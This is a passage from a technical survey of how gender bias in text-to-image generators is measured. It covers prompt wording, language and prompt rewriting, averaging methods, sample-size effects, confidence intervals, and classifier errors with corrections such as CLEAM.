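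A single "N/A" label can't distinguish these cases. The annotator would first need to record whether the image shows a person and whether it matches the occupation and action in the prompt. If it does both, the annotator would also need to record why the gender is unreadable. These labels could then determine how each image counts toward the score.

| What the picture shows | Treatment in a Neutrality score |
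|---|---|
| No person, such as a building or a leftover robot | Leave out and report as a failure |
| A person too blurred, small or distorted to read | Leave out and report as a failure |
| Only hands or another body part | Leave out, unless the prompt called for a close-up |
| A complete person whose gender is hidden by suitable clothing, equipment or pose | Count as having no readable gender |
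| A clearly visible person with few or mixed gender cues | Count as having no readable gender if several annotators agree |

Even these labels would not establish whether a faceless or androgynous figure was an error, but a separate set of prompts could help. Annotators could prompt the generator for "an androgynous doctor" or "a faceless illustration of a doctor" and compare the results with the figures from the neutral prompt whose gender they couldn't read. If the two sets look very similar, an error is less likely, particularly if the same kind of figure keeps appearing. If the generator can't draw such a figure when asked, an unrequested one is probably an error.

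The category for mixed cues would be the hardest to apply consistently. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labelled people in a large collection of web pictures, compared three labelling programs. For each pair of programs, only 65% to 67% of the people labelled "unclear" by at least one were labelled "unclear" by both. The study attributes this inconsistency to the lack of a clear standard for what counts as a visual gender cue. Human annotators would need written rules on hair, clothing and build, and preferably a way to record how sure they were.

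For the three generators that Sathe and colleagues tested, the missing labels could decide the ranking. If the same fraction of DALL-E 3's and CoDi's unreadable images deserved credit and the rest were dropped as failures, CoDi would have the higher Neutrality score only when that fraction was above about 42%. If the fractions differed, the number of images CoDi needed would range from 59 of its 270, if none of DALL-E 3's 142 deserved credit, to 189, if all of them did. To find out, someone would have to sort the 412 images by hand.

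## How prompts, sample size and averaging affect the score

Even when every image has a readable gender, the same generator can get very different scores depending on how the researcher words the prompts, how many images they generate and how they average the results. Each of these choices can change the score as much as switching generators.

### Four ways to say "a person"

The shortest neutral prompts contain only a general word for a human. Balestri gave GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image four such prompts: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Both generators ran on default settings, in the versions available on 28 January 2026. A face-analysis program called DeepFace labelled every face as a man or a woman.

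Women made up 1,969 of the 3,200 images, or 61.5%. That looks like a mild lean towards women, but neither generator had one.

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four prompts | 70.6% | 6.3% |

Gemini drew mostly women whatever the wording. GPT drew almost only men for "a human being", but 72.5% women for "someone". Most English speakers would treat the two prompts as interchangeable, but a researcher who tested only one would have reported either a strong male default or a clear female one.

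Balestri suggests that Gemini's lean may be an overcorrection by developers trying to counter male bias, and that GPT's may follow its training data more closely. Balestri treated both systems as black boxes, so the study can't test either explanation. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) had earlier found opposite defaults in two other generators. Given the single-word prompt "person", DALL-E 2 produced 70% men and Stable Diffusion produced 66% women, based on 50 images each.

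Girrbach and colleagues found much smaller effects from the five wordings they used for each prompt. "An individual" leaned slightly towards men, but no wording shifted the overall balance much in any of their five open generators. One likely reason is that their prompts also mentioned an activity, place, object or job, while Balestri's did not. In "someone mowing the lawn", the activity probably affects the gender shown more than the word "someone" does.

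### Job titles, descriptions and added details

*Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of prompt for 150 occupations. Direct prompts named the occupation, such as "accountant", and indirect prompts described it, as in "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". The researchers generated 100 images per prompt on each of five generators and measured how far each gender's share was from 50%.

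The descriptions brought the shares closer to 50% on average, but a large imbalance remained. The benefit also depended on the generator. In English, it was statistically significant for AltDiffusion but not quite for MultiFusion (p = 0.055).

The descriptions also produced more scenes of people at work and fewer portraits, so MultiFusion needed a median of 122 attempts to produce 100 visible faces, up from 109 with job titles. If faceless images count as neutral, having fewer faces could alone raise Neutrality.

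Small additions to a prompt can greatly affect which gender appears in the images. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that searches for such additions. A language model proposes a prompt word by word, and a classifier uses the image generator's internal activity to estimate which gender each version would produce. The program keeps the versions that sound natural and push the images furthest towards a chosen gender.

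On Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding "with intense focus" to a prompt about a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. Images of artists showed 58% men with no addition, 79% men with "focusing intently" and 84% women with "ethereally beautiful". For engineers, the search raised the share of women from 21% to 68%.

These are worst cases, because the program was searching for skewed results. Some of its prompts are also hard to call neutral, such as one that described an engineer serving cake in a red dress with a pearl. But a version of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had retrained to reduce bias drew 49% men on a standard list of occupation prompts and 76% men on the prompts the search had found. Good results on a template may therefore not carry over to the longer prompts that people write.

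The subject of the prompts also affects the score. In the study by Girrbach and colleagues, the most common share of women for prompts that paired a person with an object was about 40%, and few objects had a share near 0% or 100%. Most occupation prompts produced only men. A researcher could make the same generator look much more balanced by testing it on objects instead of occupations.

### The language of the prompt

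In many languages, a writer can't name a job without choosing a grammatical gender. German has "Doktor" and "Doktorin", and writers conventionally also use the masculine form when they don't know the person's gender. Translating a neutral English prompt into German may therefore add a gender cue.

*Beyond Content* tries to separate the effect of grammatical gender from that of stereotype by using 200 French, German, Spanish, Italian and Russian nouns in which the two conflict. For example, the French "une sentinelle" (a guard) is feminine, although people tend to picture a man, and the German "der Wildfang" (a tomboy) is masculine. DALL-E 3, Flux 1.1 Pro and Ideogram 3 drew each noun from prompts in the original language and from English and Chinese translations, with four templates and four images per template.

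Masculine grammar raised the share of men in readable images from about 23% for the English versions of the masculine nouns to 74% for the originals, averaged over the five languages and three generators. The largest increase was for Spanish nouns on Flux, from 10% to 85%.

Feminine grammar had a much smaller effect, raising the share of women from about 35% in English to 38% in the original languages. The direction varied: the share rose from 15% to 53% for French nouns on Flux but fell from 53% to 25% for German nouns on DALL-E 3. Compared with the Chinese versions, feminine grammar raised the share of women by an average of 18 percentage points. The researchers suspect that developers have worked harder to reduce bias in English, which would leave less room for grammar to add women, but they say they can't confirm this with their data.

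The 51-point effect of masculine grammar may be an overestimate. The published word list translates the German "Backfisch" as "teenage girl" and the French "tendron" as "young girl". If the English prompts used those translations, they specified a female and were a poor neutral baseline. The articles and adjectives in the templates also changed to match each noun, so the experiment measures the effect of a whole gendered sentence.

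Gender-neutral spelling doesn't fully solve the problem. Friedrich and colleagues tested the German gender star, which joins both forms in one word, as in "Jurist\*in" for a lawyer. The star often turned a male face into a female one, but rarely the reverse. The text encoder splits the word into a masculine stem, the star and a feminine suffix, and the star seems to have little influence, so the generator receives something close to the feminine "Juristin".

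They also found that generators came closer to parity when prompted in languages missing from the training data. The images matched those prompts poorly, and some prompts took thousands of attempts to produce 100 faces. The balance was probably random, since the generators couldn't interpret the prompts.

### Prompts that change before the image is drawn

A commercial service may change a user's prompt before it reaches the image generator. Friedrich and colleagues point out that closed systems may translate foreign-language prompts first, which could remove the grammatical gender a researcher wanted to test. A service can also have a language model add details to a short prompt.

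*Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) tested this kind of rewriting openly on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The prompts covered nine jobs that leaned towards men and five that leaned towards women, with four images per prompt. Before rewriting, eight prompts produced no women and four produced no men. A generator at exact parity would produce four men for one prompt in 16 on average, and four women equally often, so among 14 prompts we would expect about one with no women and one with no men.

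After the language models rewrote the prompts, the number whose images lacked the underrepresented gender fell to zero with Claude, one with ChatGPT and two with Mistral, all close to what chance would produce. It was still seven with Llama. Claude and ChatGPT often did better because they described visible features, whereas a weaker rewrite might only add the word "diverse". Sometimes the language models varied age, ethnicity or mood but did little to vary gender, because they had not predicted that the job would produce mostly images of women.

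A score measured through a commercial service describes the whole service, including any rewriting of the prompt by a language model. The company could change the score by editing that model's instructions, even if the image generator stays the same. If the service returns the rewritten prompt, researchers should save it with each image. Otherwise they can't tell whether a difference between two services comes from the generators or from the rewritten prompts.

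### Pooled scores and cancellation

A researcher can add up the image counts from all the prompts and calculate one pooled score, or score each prompt separately and average the scores. The two methods can give opposite results.

Suppose a generator draws 20 women for "a photo of a nurse" and 20 men for "a photo of a surgeon". Across both prompts, the counts are 20 women and 20 men. A simple bias score, |m − f| / (m + f), where m and f are the numbers of men and women, is 0, which means perfect parity. Pooled Neutrality is 20 / (20 + 40) = 0.33, the score for an equal split.

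Each prompt has a bias score of 1 and a Neutrality score of 0, the worst possible values, so the per-prompt averages are also 1 and 0. A second generator that drew ten women and ten men for each job would have the same pooled scores as the first, but its per-prompt averages would be 0 for bias and 0.33 for Neutrality.

Averaging by prompt only helps if the researcher first removes the sign from each prompt's score. Average Gender keeps the sign, so the nurse prompt scores +1, the surgeon prompt scores −1, and the average is again 0. Friedrich and colleagues calculated a signed average and found that it was nearly always close to zero, even though most of their prompts were clearly skewed. They left it out of their main results because it would have misled readers.

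Balestri's counts show how much the choice matters in practice. The scores below are new calculations from the published results.

| Images | Bias score, pooled | Bias score, per-prompt average | Neutrality, pooled | Neutrality, per-prompt average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Both together | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

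Gemini's bias score is the same whether its prompts are pooled or averaged, because all four leaned towards women. GPT's pooled score looks better than its average because the women from "someone" offset some of the men from the other prompts. Pooling the two generators hides even more bias. For "an individual", GPT drew 92.0% men and Gemini 10.2%, which combine to 51.1%. The pooled Neutrality for that prompt is 0.32, almost the maximum, while the separate scores are 0.04 and 0.05.

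Researchers can also accidentally make skews cancel out by choosing a balanced list of prompts. Plitsis and colleagues got 53% men from Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a list of occupations compiled by other researchers. They attribute the near-even result to the list's mix of jobs stereotyped as male and as female, which made the skews offset each other. Skews also offset each other in *Beyond Content*, where the English prompts produced about 46% men overall, weighted by the number of nouns, but only 23% for one group of nouns and 65% for the other.

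A pooled score is still useful for some questions. The publisher of a textbook with hundreds of generated pictures may want to know how many women appear in the whole book, and pooled counts can be used to estimate this if the prompts resemble the ones used for the book. A per-prompt average is better for finding out whether the generator ties particular jobs to one gender. Publishing the counts for every prompt lets readers calculate both.

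### The small-sample floor

Per-prompt averages make even a perfectly balanced generator look biased if there are only a few images per prompt.

Take a generator that draws a woman or a man with equal probability, like a coin toss, and ask it for four images. There are 16 equally likely sequences of women and men. Six of them contain two of each and have a bias score of 0. Eight contain three of one gender and one of the other and score 0.5. The remaining two contain only one gender and score 1. The average is

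(6 × 0 + 8 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 16 = 0.375

The generator has no bias, but its expected score is 0.375. The bias score can't go below zero, so chance imbalances towards women and towards men both raise it instead of cancelling out.

For any even number of images n, the expected score at exact parity is

C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the images. With 20 images this is 184,756 / 1,048,576, or about 0.18.

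Chance has the opposite effect on Neutrality, because any accidental imbalance lowers it from 1/3. The next table shows how often each gender split occurs in sets of 20 images from a generator at exact parity.

| Split, in either direction | Probability | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| 10–10 | 17.6% | 0.333 |
| 11–9 | 32.0% | 0.290 |
| 12–8 | 24.0% | 0.250 |
| 13–7 | 14.8% | 0.212 |
| 14–6 or more uneven | 11.5% | 0.160 on average |

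Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results gives an average of 0.26, well below the generator's true score of 0.33. Generating more images closes the gap slowly.

| Images per prompt | Average bias score at parity | Average Neutrality at parity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.196 |
| 10 | 0.246 | 0.237 |
| 20 | 0.176 | 0.262 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.299 |
| 200 | 0.056 | 0.309 |
| 400 | 0.040 | 0.316 |
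| No sampling error | 0 | 0.333 |

For a perfectly balanced generator, the expected bias score is roughly 0.8 / √n, where n is the number of images per prompt, so halving it takes four times as many images per prompt. Adding prompts doesn't reduce it, because every prompt contributes the same expected upward error. With 1,000 prompts and 20 images each, the average bias score would settle very close to 0.18.

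The floor mainly affects generators close to parity. If the true share of men is 90%, a sample of 20 will almost never contain more women than men, and the average bias score will be very close to the correct 0.8. Subtracting 0.18 from every score would therefore overcorrect skewed prompts. One alternative is to calculate (nd² − 1) / (n − 1) for each prompt, where d is the bias score and n is the sample size. On average, this equals the square of the true score. Individual results can be negative, but the errors tend to cancel over many prompts.

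The floor also affects claims about how many prompts are "unbiased". *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 100 prompts on three generators and classed only 6% of the 300 results as unbiased. If "unbiased" means a score of exactly 0, the figure should be low even for a fair generator, because it would split 20 images evenly only 18% of the time and 100 images only 8%.

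Their other results are much harder to explain by chance. Nearly 90% of the scores were above 0.2 or below −0.2, compared with the roughly 26% expected from a fair generator making 20 images per prompt. In 31.7% of the results, every image showed a man.

### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval shows how much a result might change if the researcher generated a new set of images. For the share p of women among n readable images, the Wilson interval is a good choice because it works even when the share is 0% or 100%:

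[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z = 1.96. Ten women in 20 images gives an interval from 30% to 70%, and no women in 20 gives one from 0% to 16%. With 400 images the intervals are much narrower. GPT's 72.5% women for "someone" has an interval from 68% to 77%, so sampling error does not explain its switch from men to women.

A researcher can convert the interval for a share into one for Neutrality. If 13 of 20 images show men, the Neutrality score is 0.21 and the interval for the share of men runs from 43% to 82%. Neutrality is 0.10 at 82% and reaches its maximum of 0.33 at parity, which lies within that range, so the researcher should report a score of 0.21 with an interval from 0.10 to 0.33. Converting only the two ends of the range would miss the maximum.

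Small samples can also make the effects of wording look more precise than they are. *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) started with the prompt "a respected doctor at the hospital", for which 16% of the images showed women, and removed one word at a time. The share of women rose to 53% without "doctor" and fell to 0% without "hospital". The shares for the shortened prompts are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests each prompt had about 15 images. If so, the interval for the prompt without "hospital" would run from 0% to 20%, and the drop from 16% could easily be chance. The rise after removing "doctor" would be more convincing, with an interval from 30% to 75%.

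An average over many prompts has a second source of error, since a different list of prompts would have given a different result. The bootstrap is a common way to account for both sources. The researcher draws a new list of prompts at random from the original list, allowing repeats, then does the same with the images for each prompt, and recalculates the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives an approximate interval. When comparing two generators, the researcher should use the same prompts for both and calculate an interval for the difference.

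This procedure doesn't remove the small-sample floor. In the example with 1,000 prompts and 20 images each, the usual interval for the average bias score would be about 0.17 to 0.18, which excludes the true value of 0. Researchers should therefore also report what a generator at exact parity would score with the same numbers of prompts and images.

Friedrich and colleagues include such a baseline in their charts, but they set it too high. They simulated each gender's share with a standard deviation of 0.1, whereas 100 coin tosses have a standard deviation of 0.05. Their simulation therefore gives an expected distance from 50% of about 0.08 instead of about 0.04. This makes their test stricter, so the skews they found well above the baseline still count as evidence of bias. However, results close to the baseline could look like pure chance when they are about twice as far from parity as chance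 would produce.

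## How the gender classifier changes the score

Generating more images reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct mistakes in the labels. A classifier that labels one woman in ten as a man will do so whether the sample has a hundred images or a million. It may also fail to label pictures that most people would find clear. Wrong labels and missing labels change the scores in different ways, and someone checking for one problem can easily miss the other.

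### How classifiers assign a gender

Face classifiers learn from photographs of faces that people have labelled. FairFace is a neural network that predicts gender, race and age, and it was trained on a photo collection of the same name. Researchers normally run it after a face detector, so a picture with no detectable face gets no label. DeepFace is a collection of similar networks. MiVOLO crops the picture to the whole person before predicting a gender, so it can label people whose faces are hidden.

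CLIP is a more general program, trained on pictures and their captions, that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. A researcher gives it the captions "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and the better match becomes the label. One caption always matches better, so plain CLIP labels every picture male or female, even one of an empty room.

Two variants don't require CLIP to assign a gender to every image. CLIP-Prob discards images in which a face detector finds no face, then discards any image for which CLIP's confidence is below 90%. CLIP-Uncertain checks whether the image looks more like a person than an object, then adds a third caption option describing a person of uncertain gender.

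Models such as BLIP-2 and InternVL take a picture and a question, and answer in words. A typical question is "does the person look like a male or a female?" The wording determines whether the model can decline to answer. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) required GPT-5.5 to answer "male" or "female" for every person in the foreground. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* instead told three models to answer only if they were sure and could see visual cues.

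Human annotators choose from similar categories by eye. Researchers usually treat the annotators' labels as correct when testing a classifier, but the labels record perceived gender, so different annotators can label the same picture differently.

*Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) argues that a gender label can be useful for measuring discrimination against people perceived as women, even though no program can read a person's gender identity. The paper recommends measuring perception in a specific setting. A hiring study, for instance, could ask recruiters what gender they infer from a résumé. By the same reasoning, the best annotators for a set of textbook illustrations might be the students and teachers who will use the book.

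Dong and Wang consider all gender prediction harmful to some degree. They object even to labelling invented people, because this also reinforces categories that limit how real people can define their own gender. They therefore want researchers to use gender labels only when the benefits justify the harm and no reasonable alternative exists.

### Seven classifiers compared with hand labels

A classifier has to reject images with no readable gender and label the others correctly. Studies often report only how many of the labels are correct. A classifier that rejected every difficult image could do very well on that measure and still produce a misleading neutrality score.

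Lyu and colleagues measured both abilities. They generated 6,000 images with SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, using each model to produce 20 images for each of 100 prompts. Each prompt described "one real person" with a particular occupation, personality trait, activity, object or place.

Three of the researchers agreed on labelling rules using 150 sample images. Two annotators then labelled the whole set independently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They then discussed their disagreements and counted an image as unreadable if they still couldn't agree on a gender.

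The final labels were 63.5% men, 24.0% women and 12.5% unreadable. The unreadable images showed several people, nobody, or a person whose face was blurred or out of view. SDXL had the highest share of unreadable images, at 18.3%, and Stable Diffusion 3 had the lowest, at 7.2%.

The researchers then ran seven existing classifiers on the same images, including Face++, a commercial face-analysis service. They also tested CLIP-Enhance, a combined classifier of their own.

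| Classifier | Clear images kept | Unreadable images rejected | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 0% | 97.5% | 90.2% |
| CLIP-Prob | 19.1% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 94.3% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 66.2% | 45.1% | 96.5% | 37.4% |
| BLIP-2 | 63.7% | 38.3% | 98.8% | 88.3% |
| Face++ | 97.9% | 71.2% | 98.1% | 77.1% |
| MiVOLO | 98.9% | 15.0% | 98.8% | 81.4% |
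| FairFace | 98.4% | 71.6% | 98.7% | 88.3% |
| CLIP-Enhance | 97.5% | 82.9% | 99.0% | 92.4% |

The last two columns cover only the clear images that each program kept. Every program labelled men more accurately than women. CLIP-Uncertain labelled women so inaccurately that a generator that produced equal numbers of men and women would appear to produce about 80% men.

BLIP-2 labelled 64% of the clear images and 62% of the unreadable ones, so a missing label was almost no help in identifying images that a person couldn't read. Missing labels from the face classifiers FairFace and Face++ were a much better sign, because most of the unreadable images had no detectable face.

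Lyu and colleagues then calculated the bias score |m − f| / (m + f) from each program's labels and averaged it over the prompts.

| Labels from | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 | Dreamlike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.752 | 0.730 | 0.631 |
| CLIP | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.600 |
| CLIP-Prob | 0.820 | 0.794 | 0.801 |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 0.813 | 0.764 | 0.718 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.796 | 0.755 | 0.662 |
| Face++ | 0.768 | no result | 0.594 |
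| MiVOLO | 0.759 | 0.716 | 0.613 |
| FairFace | 0.763 | 0.726 | 0.596 |
| CLIP-Enhance | 0.756 | 0.721 | 0.628 |

The largest error was in CLIP-Prob's score for Dreamlike, which was 26.95% too high. Dreamlike was the least biased generator according to the human annotators, but this error moved it to second in CLIP-Prob's ranking, behind SDXL and ahead of Stable Diffusion 3.

CLIP-Prob's labels were 98.2% correct, but it discarded 4,244 clear images and kept an average of only about three per prompt and generator. With three images per prompt, a perfectly balanced generator has an average bias score of 0.5 by chance alone, so the small number of images could explain much of the overestimate. It would also explain why the error was largest for Dreamlike, the generator closest to parity.

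Plain CLIP changed the ranking too, making Stable Diffusion 3 look more biased than SDXL. This is probably because CLIP assigned a gender to all of SDXL's unreadable pictures. If some of those labels were close to random, they would have made SDXL look more balanced than it was.

A classifier can also give an accurate overall score while making errors on individual prompts. MiVOLO's overall scores were within 3% of the human ones, but its signed score for individual Dreamlike prompts was off by an average of 0.209 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.108 for FairFace. Some of MiVOLO's errors must have cancelled out in the overall score. FairFace would be the better choice for finding out which occupations were most skewed.

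CLIP-Enhance combines a face detector with CLIP. It rejects images that have no clear face or in which the second-largest person takes up more than half as much area as the largest. It then crops the image to the main person and uses CLIP to assign the gender. Its bias scores differed from the human scores by 0.47% to 1.23%, the best overall result. But Lyu and colleagues designed it after studying the other programs' errors and tested it on the same 6,000 images, so it may do worse on new ones.

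### What a check of the labels can miss

Sathe and colleagues checked 100 BLIP-2 labels by hand and found no errors. Lyu and colleagues found that 96.6% of BLIP-2's gender labels were correct, but that it failed to label 36.3% of the clear images. Checking only the "male" and "female" labels can't reveal this problem, so the researcher also has to count how many of the unlabeled images have a readable gender.

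The 36.3% figure may not apply to the earlier study, because the instructions were different. Lyu and colleagues instructed BLIP-2 to choose between male and female, while Sathe and colleagues also allowed "N/A". BLIP-2 answered "N/A" for only 3 of SDXL's 1,016 images, so it can't have rejected a third of all clear pictures in that study, though it could still have rejected some of CoDi's readable images.

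Missing labels can greatly affect Neutrality, which gives credit for images with no readable gender. Suppose a generator draws 750 men and 250 women, all perfectly clear. Its true score is

250 / (750 + 1,000) = 0.143

Now suppose the classifier fails to label 36.3% of the images, regardless of gender, and makes no other mistakes. On average it will report 477.75 men, 159.25 women and 363 images with no readable gender. The score becomes

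(159.25 + 363) / (477.75 + 1,000) = 0.353

The generator now scores higher on neutrality than one that draws equal numbers of women and men whom the classifier can label, although three quarters of its people are still men. The bias score |m − f| / (m + f) does not change, because both counts shrink by the same proportion. It is 500 / 1,000 = 0.5 before the rejections and 318.5 / 637 = 0.5 after them. Neutrality would also stay at 0.143 if the researcher left out the unlabelled images.

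### How wrong labels change the balance

Plain CLIP assigns a gender to every image, so its only errors are wrong labels. Lyu and colleagues found that it labelled 97.45% of men and 90.15% of women correctly. At those rates, if a generator draws 500 men and 500 women, CLIP will on average label 487.25 of the men and 49.25 of the women as male. The total is 536.5 images, or 53.7%, so a balanced generator appears to favour men.

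The effect depends on the generator's true balance.

| True share of men | Measured share of men | True Neutrality | Measured Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.6% | 0.053 | 0.103 |
| 50% | 53.7% | 0.333 | 0.302 |
| 79.4% | 79.4% | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| 90% | 88.7% | 0.053 | 0.060 |

These error rates pull the measured share of men towards 79.4%, where as many women are labelled as men as men are labelled as women. The distortion is greatest when a generator draws mostly women, because the classifier makes more mistakes on women. A generator that draws 10% men appears almost twice as neutral as it is, while one that draws 90% men gets nearly the right score. This could make stereotypes about nurses look milder than equally strong stereotypes about engineers.

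Labelling errors of this size rarely change the conclusion when results are heavily skewed. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used DeepFace to label 8,100 images from several generations of image models, and DeepFace classed 76.4% of them as male. If only half the images showed men, DeepFace would have had to mislabel about 53% of the women, even if it labelled every man correctly, which the study reasonably calls implausible.

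Results near parity are less reliable. The same study marks 16 of its 80 combinations of occupation and open-source model as only indicative because they were within 9.8 percentage points of an even split. That margin accounts for chance, but a few points of labelling error could also change which gender appears more often.

### Correcting for known errors

If the error rates are known, a researcher can work backwards from the measured share to the true one. Let p be the true share of men, A the classifier's accuracy on men and B its accuracy on women. The images labelled male are the correctly labelled men plus the mislabelled women, so the measured share q is

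q = pA + (1 − p)(1 − B)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − 1 + B) / (A + B − 1)

For the balanced generator that CLIP measured as 53.65% male, the formula gives (0.5365 − 1 + 0.9015) / (0.9745 + 0.9015 − 1) = 0.438 / 0.876 = 0.5, which is the true share.

The correction makes the result less precise. Dividing by 0.876 widens a confidence interval by about 14%. With CLIP-Uncertain's accuracies, the divisor is 0.34, so the interval becomes about three times as wide. If A + B equals 1, the classifier is no better than guessing, and no correction is possible. Chance can push a corrected share below 0 or above 1, and the researcher should then report 0 or 1, whichever is closer.

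The classifier's accuracies are estimates. If a researcher tests a classifier on 100 women and it gets 90 right, the 95% interval for its accuracy on women is about 83% to 94%. With those values, the corrected share of men in the example above ranges from 45% to 52%, even if every other number is exact.

A similar formula works for unreadable images. Let u be their true share. FairFace rejected 71.56% of the unreadable images and 1.56% of the clear ones in the test by Lyu and colleagues, so the share it rejects is

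rejected share = 0.7156u + 0.0156(1 − u)

If FairFace rejects 14.4% of a generator's images, u, the true share of unreadable images, is about 18.3%. BLIP-2's labels can't be used to estimate u this way, because BLIP-2 would reject 36.3% of the images if all of them were clear and 38.3% if none were. Sampling error in a set of 1,000 images is larger than that difference. No formula can recover u from such labels, so the researcher would need a better classifier or a hand count.

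### CLEAM

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, turned the correction for labelling errors into a full measurement method called CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement). The researcher draws 30 batches of 400 images, runs the classifier on each batch, and averages the measured shares. CLEAM then applies the formula above to the average and to both ends of its 95% confidence interval, which is calculated from the variation between batches.

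CLEAM assumes that every image belongs to one of two groups and that the classifier always gives an answer. It also assumes that errors on different images are independent and that the classifier's accuracy on each group is known and constant. Its intervals therefore leave out uncertainty about those accuracies.

To test the method, Teo and colleagues paid online workers to label about 9,000 images from each of two face generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, which don't take text prompts. They also collected labels for about 2,000 images that Stable Diffusion generated from four gender-neutral prompts.

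Hand labels classed 64.2% of the StyleGAN2 faces as women. A classifier with an average accuracy of about 97% gave a share of 61.0%, which CLEAM corrected to 63.8%. CLEAM improved the estimate more for a weaker classifier that labelled 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men correctly. That classifier gave a share of 53.2%, which looks close to parity, and CLEAM corrected it to 63.6%.

The Stable Diffusion results below use CLIP as the classifier. Each prompt began "A photo with the face of".

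| Prompt ending | True share of women | CLIP alone | With CLEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| an individual | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
| a human being | 26.2% | 27.7% | 26.3% |
| one person | 22.6% | 24.1% | 23.0% |
| a person | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

CLIP's uncorrected results were already within two percentage points of the true share. Teo and colleagues report errors as a proportion of that share, which makes them look larger. For "an individual", a gap of 1.7 points becomes an error of 9.14%. A gap that small wouldn't change the assessment of a generator that draws 81% men, but it could matter when comparing generators with similar scores.

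Teo and colleagues also tested CLEAM on real photographs, which they mixed in known proportions to imitate generators with different biases. CLEAM reduced the average error from 2.8%–6.9% to at most 0.75%. They also compared it with BBSE, an existing correction method for classifiers used on data with a different mix of groups than their training data. BBSE left errors of 3.4% to 4.2% on the face generators, while CLEAM's average errors were 0.4% to 1.2%.

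The researchers argue that classifier error casts doubt on some earlier claims of reduced bias. Three methods had reported relative improvements of 0.32%, 0.75% and 2.35%, all smaller than the 4.98% error of the best classifier in the StyleGAN2 gender test. However, if a classifier's error rates stay constant, the formula for q shows that the measured share changes by A + B − 1 times the change in the true share. This factor is 0.93 for the best classifier, so it would make a real change look 7% smaller but couldn't make a change appear where there was none. The doubt is more serious when the new method also changes how the people look, because the classifier's error rates may then change too.

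### When error rates don't carry over

Teo and colleagues took their classifier accuracies from real photographs and found them close enough to those on their generated images, but this won't always work. On their portraits, CLIP was more accurate on women (99.8%) than on men (97.5%), while Lyu and colleagues found it less accurate on women (90.15%) than on men (97.45%).

Correcting a result with the wrong error rates can make it less accurate. Suppose CLIP has the error rates that Lyu and colleagues found, and so measures a balanced generator as 53.65% male. Correcting this figure with the rates from Teo and colleagues gives 54.9%, which is further from the true 50%.

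The difference probably comes from the pictures. Teo and colleagues asked for photos of faces, while Lyu and colleagues asked for people in many situations, and some of those pictures would have shown smaller faces or work clothes. Race can matter too. Dong and Wang cite a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru, which found that face-analysis programs predicted gender less accurately for Black women. Making a generator's output more racially diverse could therefore change the measured share of women even if the true share stayed the same.

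Recent tests show how much a classifier's accuracy depends on the images. In *Embedding Arithmetic*, Sambandham and Schön (2026) compared three classifiers on portraits from FLUX.1-dev. They later repeated the comparison on 1,832 faces from group scenes by FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026). *BiasIG* used 1,000 generated images of people of different races, sexes and ages, labelled by ten trained annotators.

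| Test images | FairFace | CLIP | DeepFace | BLIP-2 | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 portraits | 100% | 100% | 95.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Faces from FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 group scenes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 92.7% | not tested | not tested |
| 1,000 images in *BiasIG* | not tested | 87.2% | not tested | 97.4% | 100% |

CLIP was almost perfect in the first two tests but misclassified about one image in eight in the third. Sambandham and Schön made the task easier by cropping the pictures to the faces. They also named the gender in their prompts (for example, three Black women) and used the prompt as the correct label. Such prompts may produce people with more obvious markers of gender than "a photo of a doctor" would.

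The group-scene test used only images in which a face detector found the requested number of people. The three classifiers agreed closely on these faces, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94 for gender (1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that FairFace and CLIP can label clear faces from recent generators. It doesn't show how they would label a welder in a mask, because the face detection step would probably have excluded that image.

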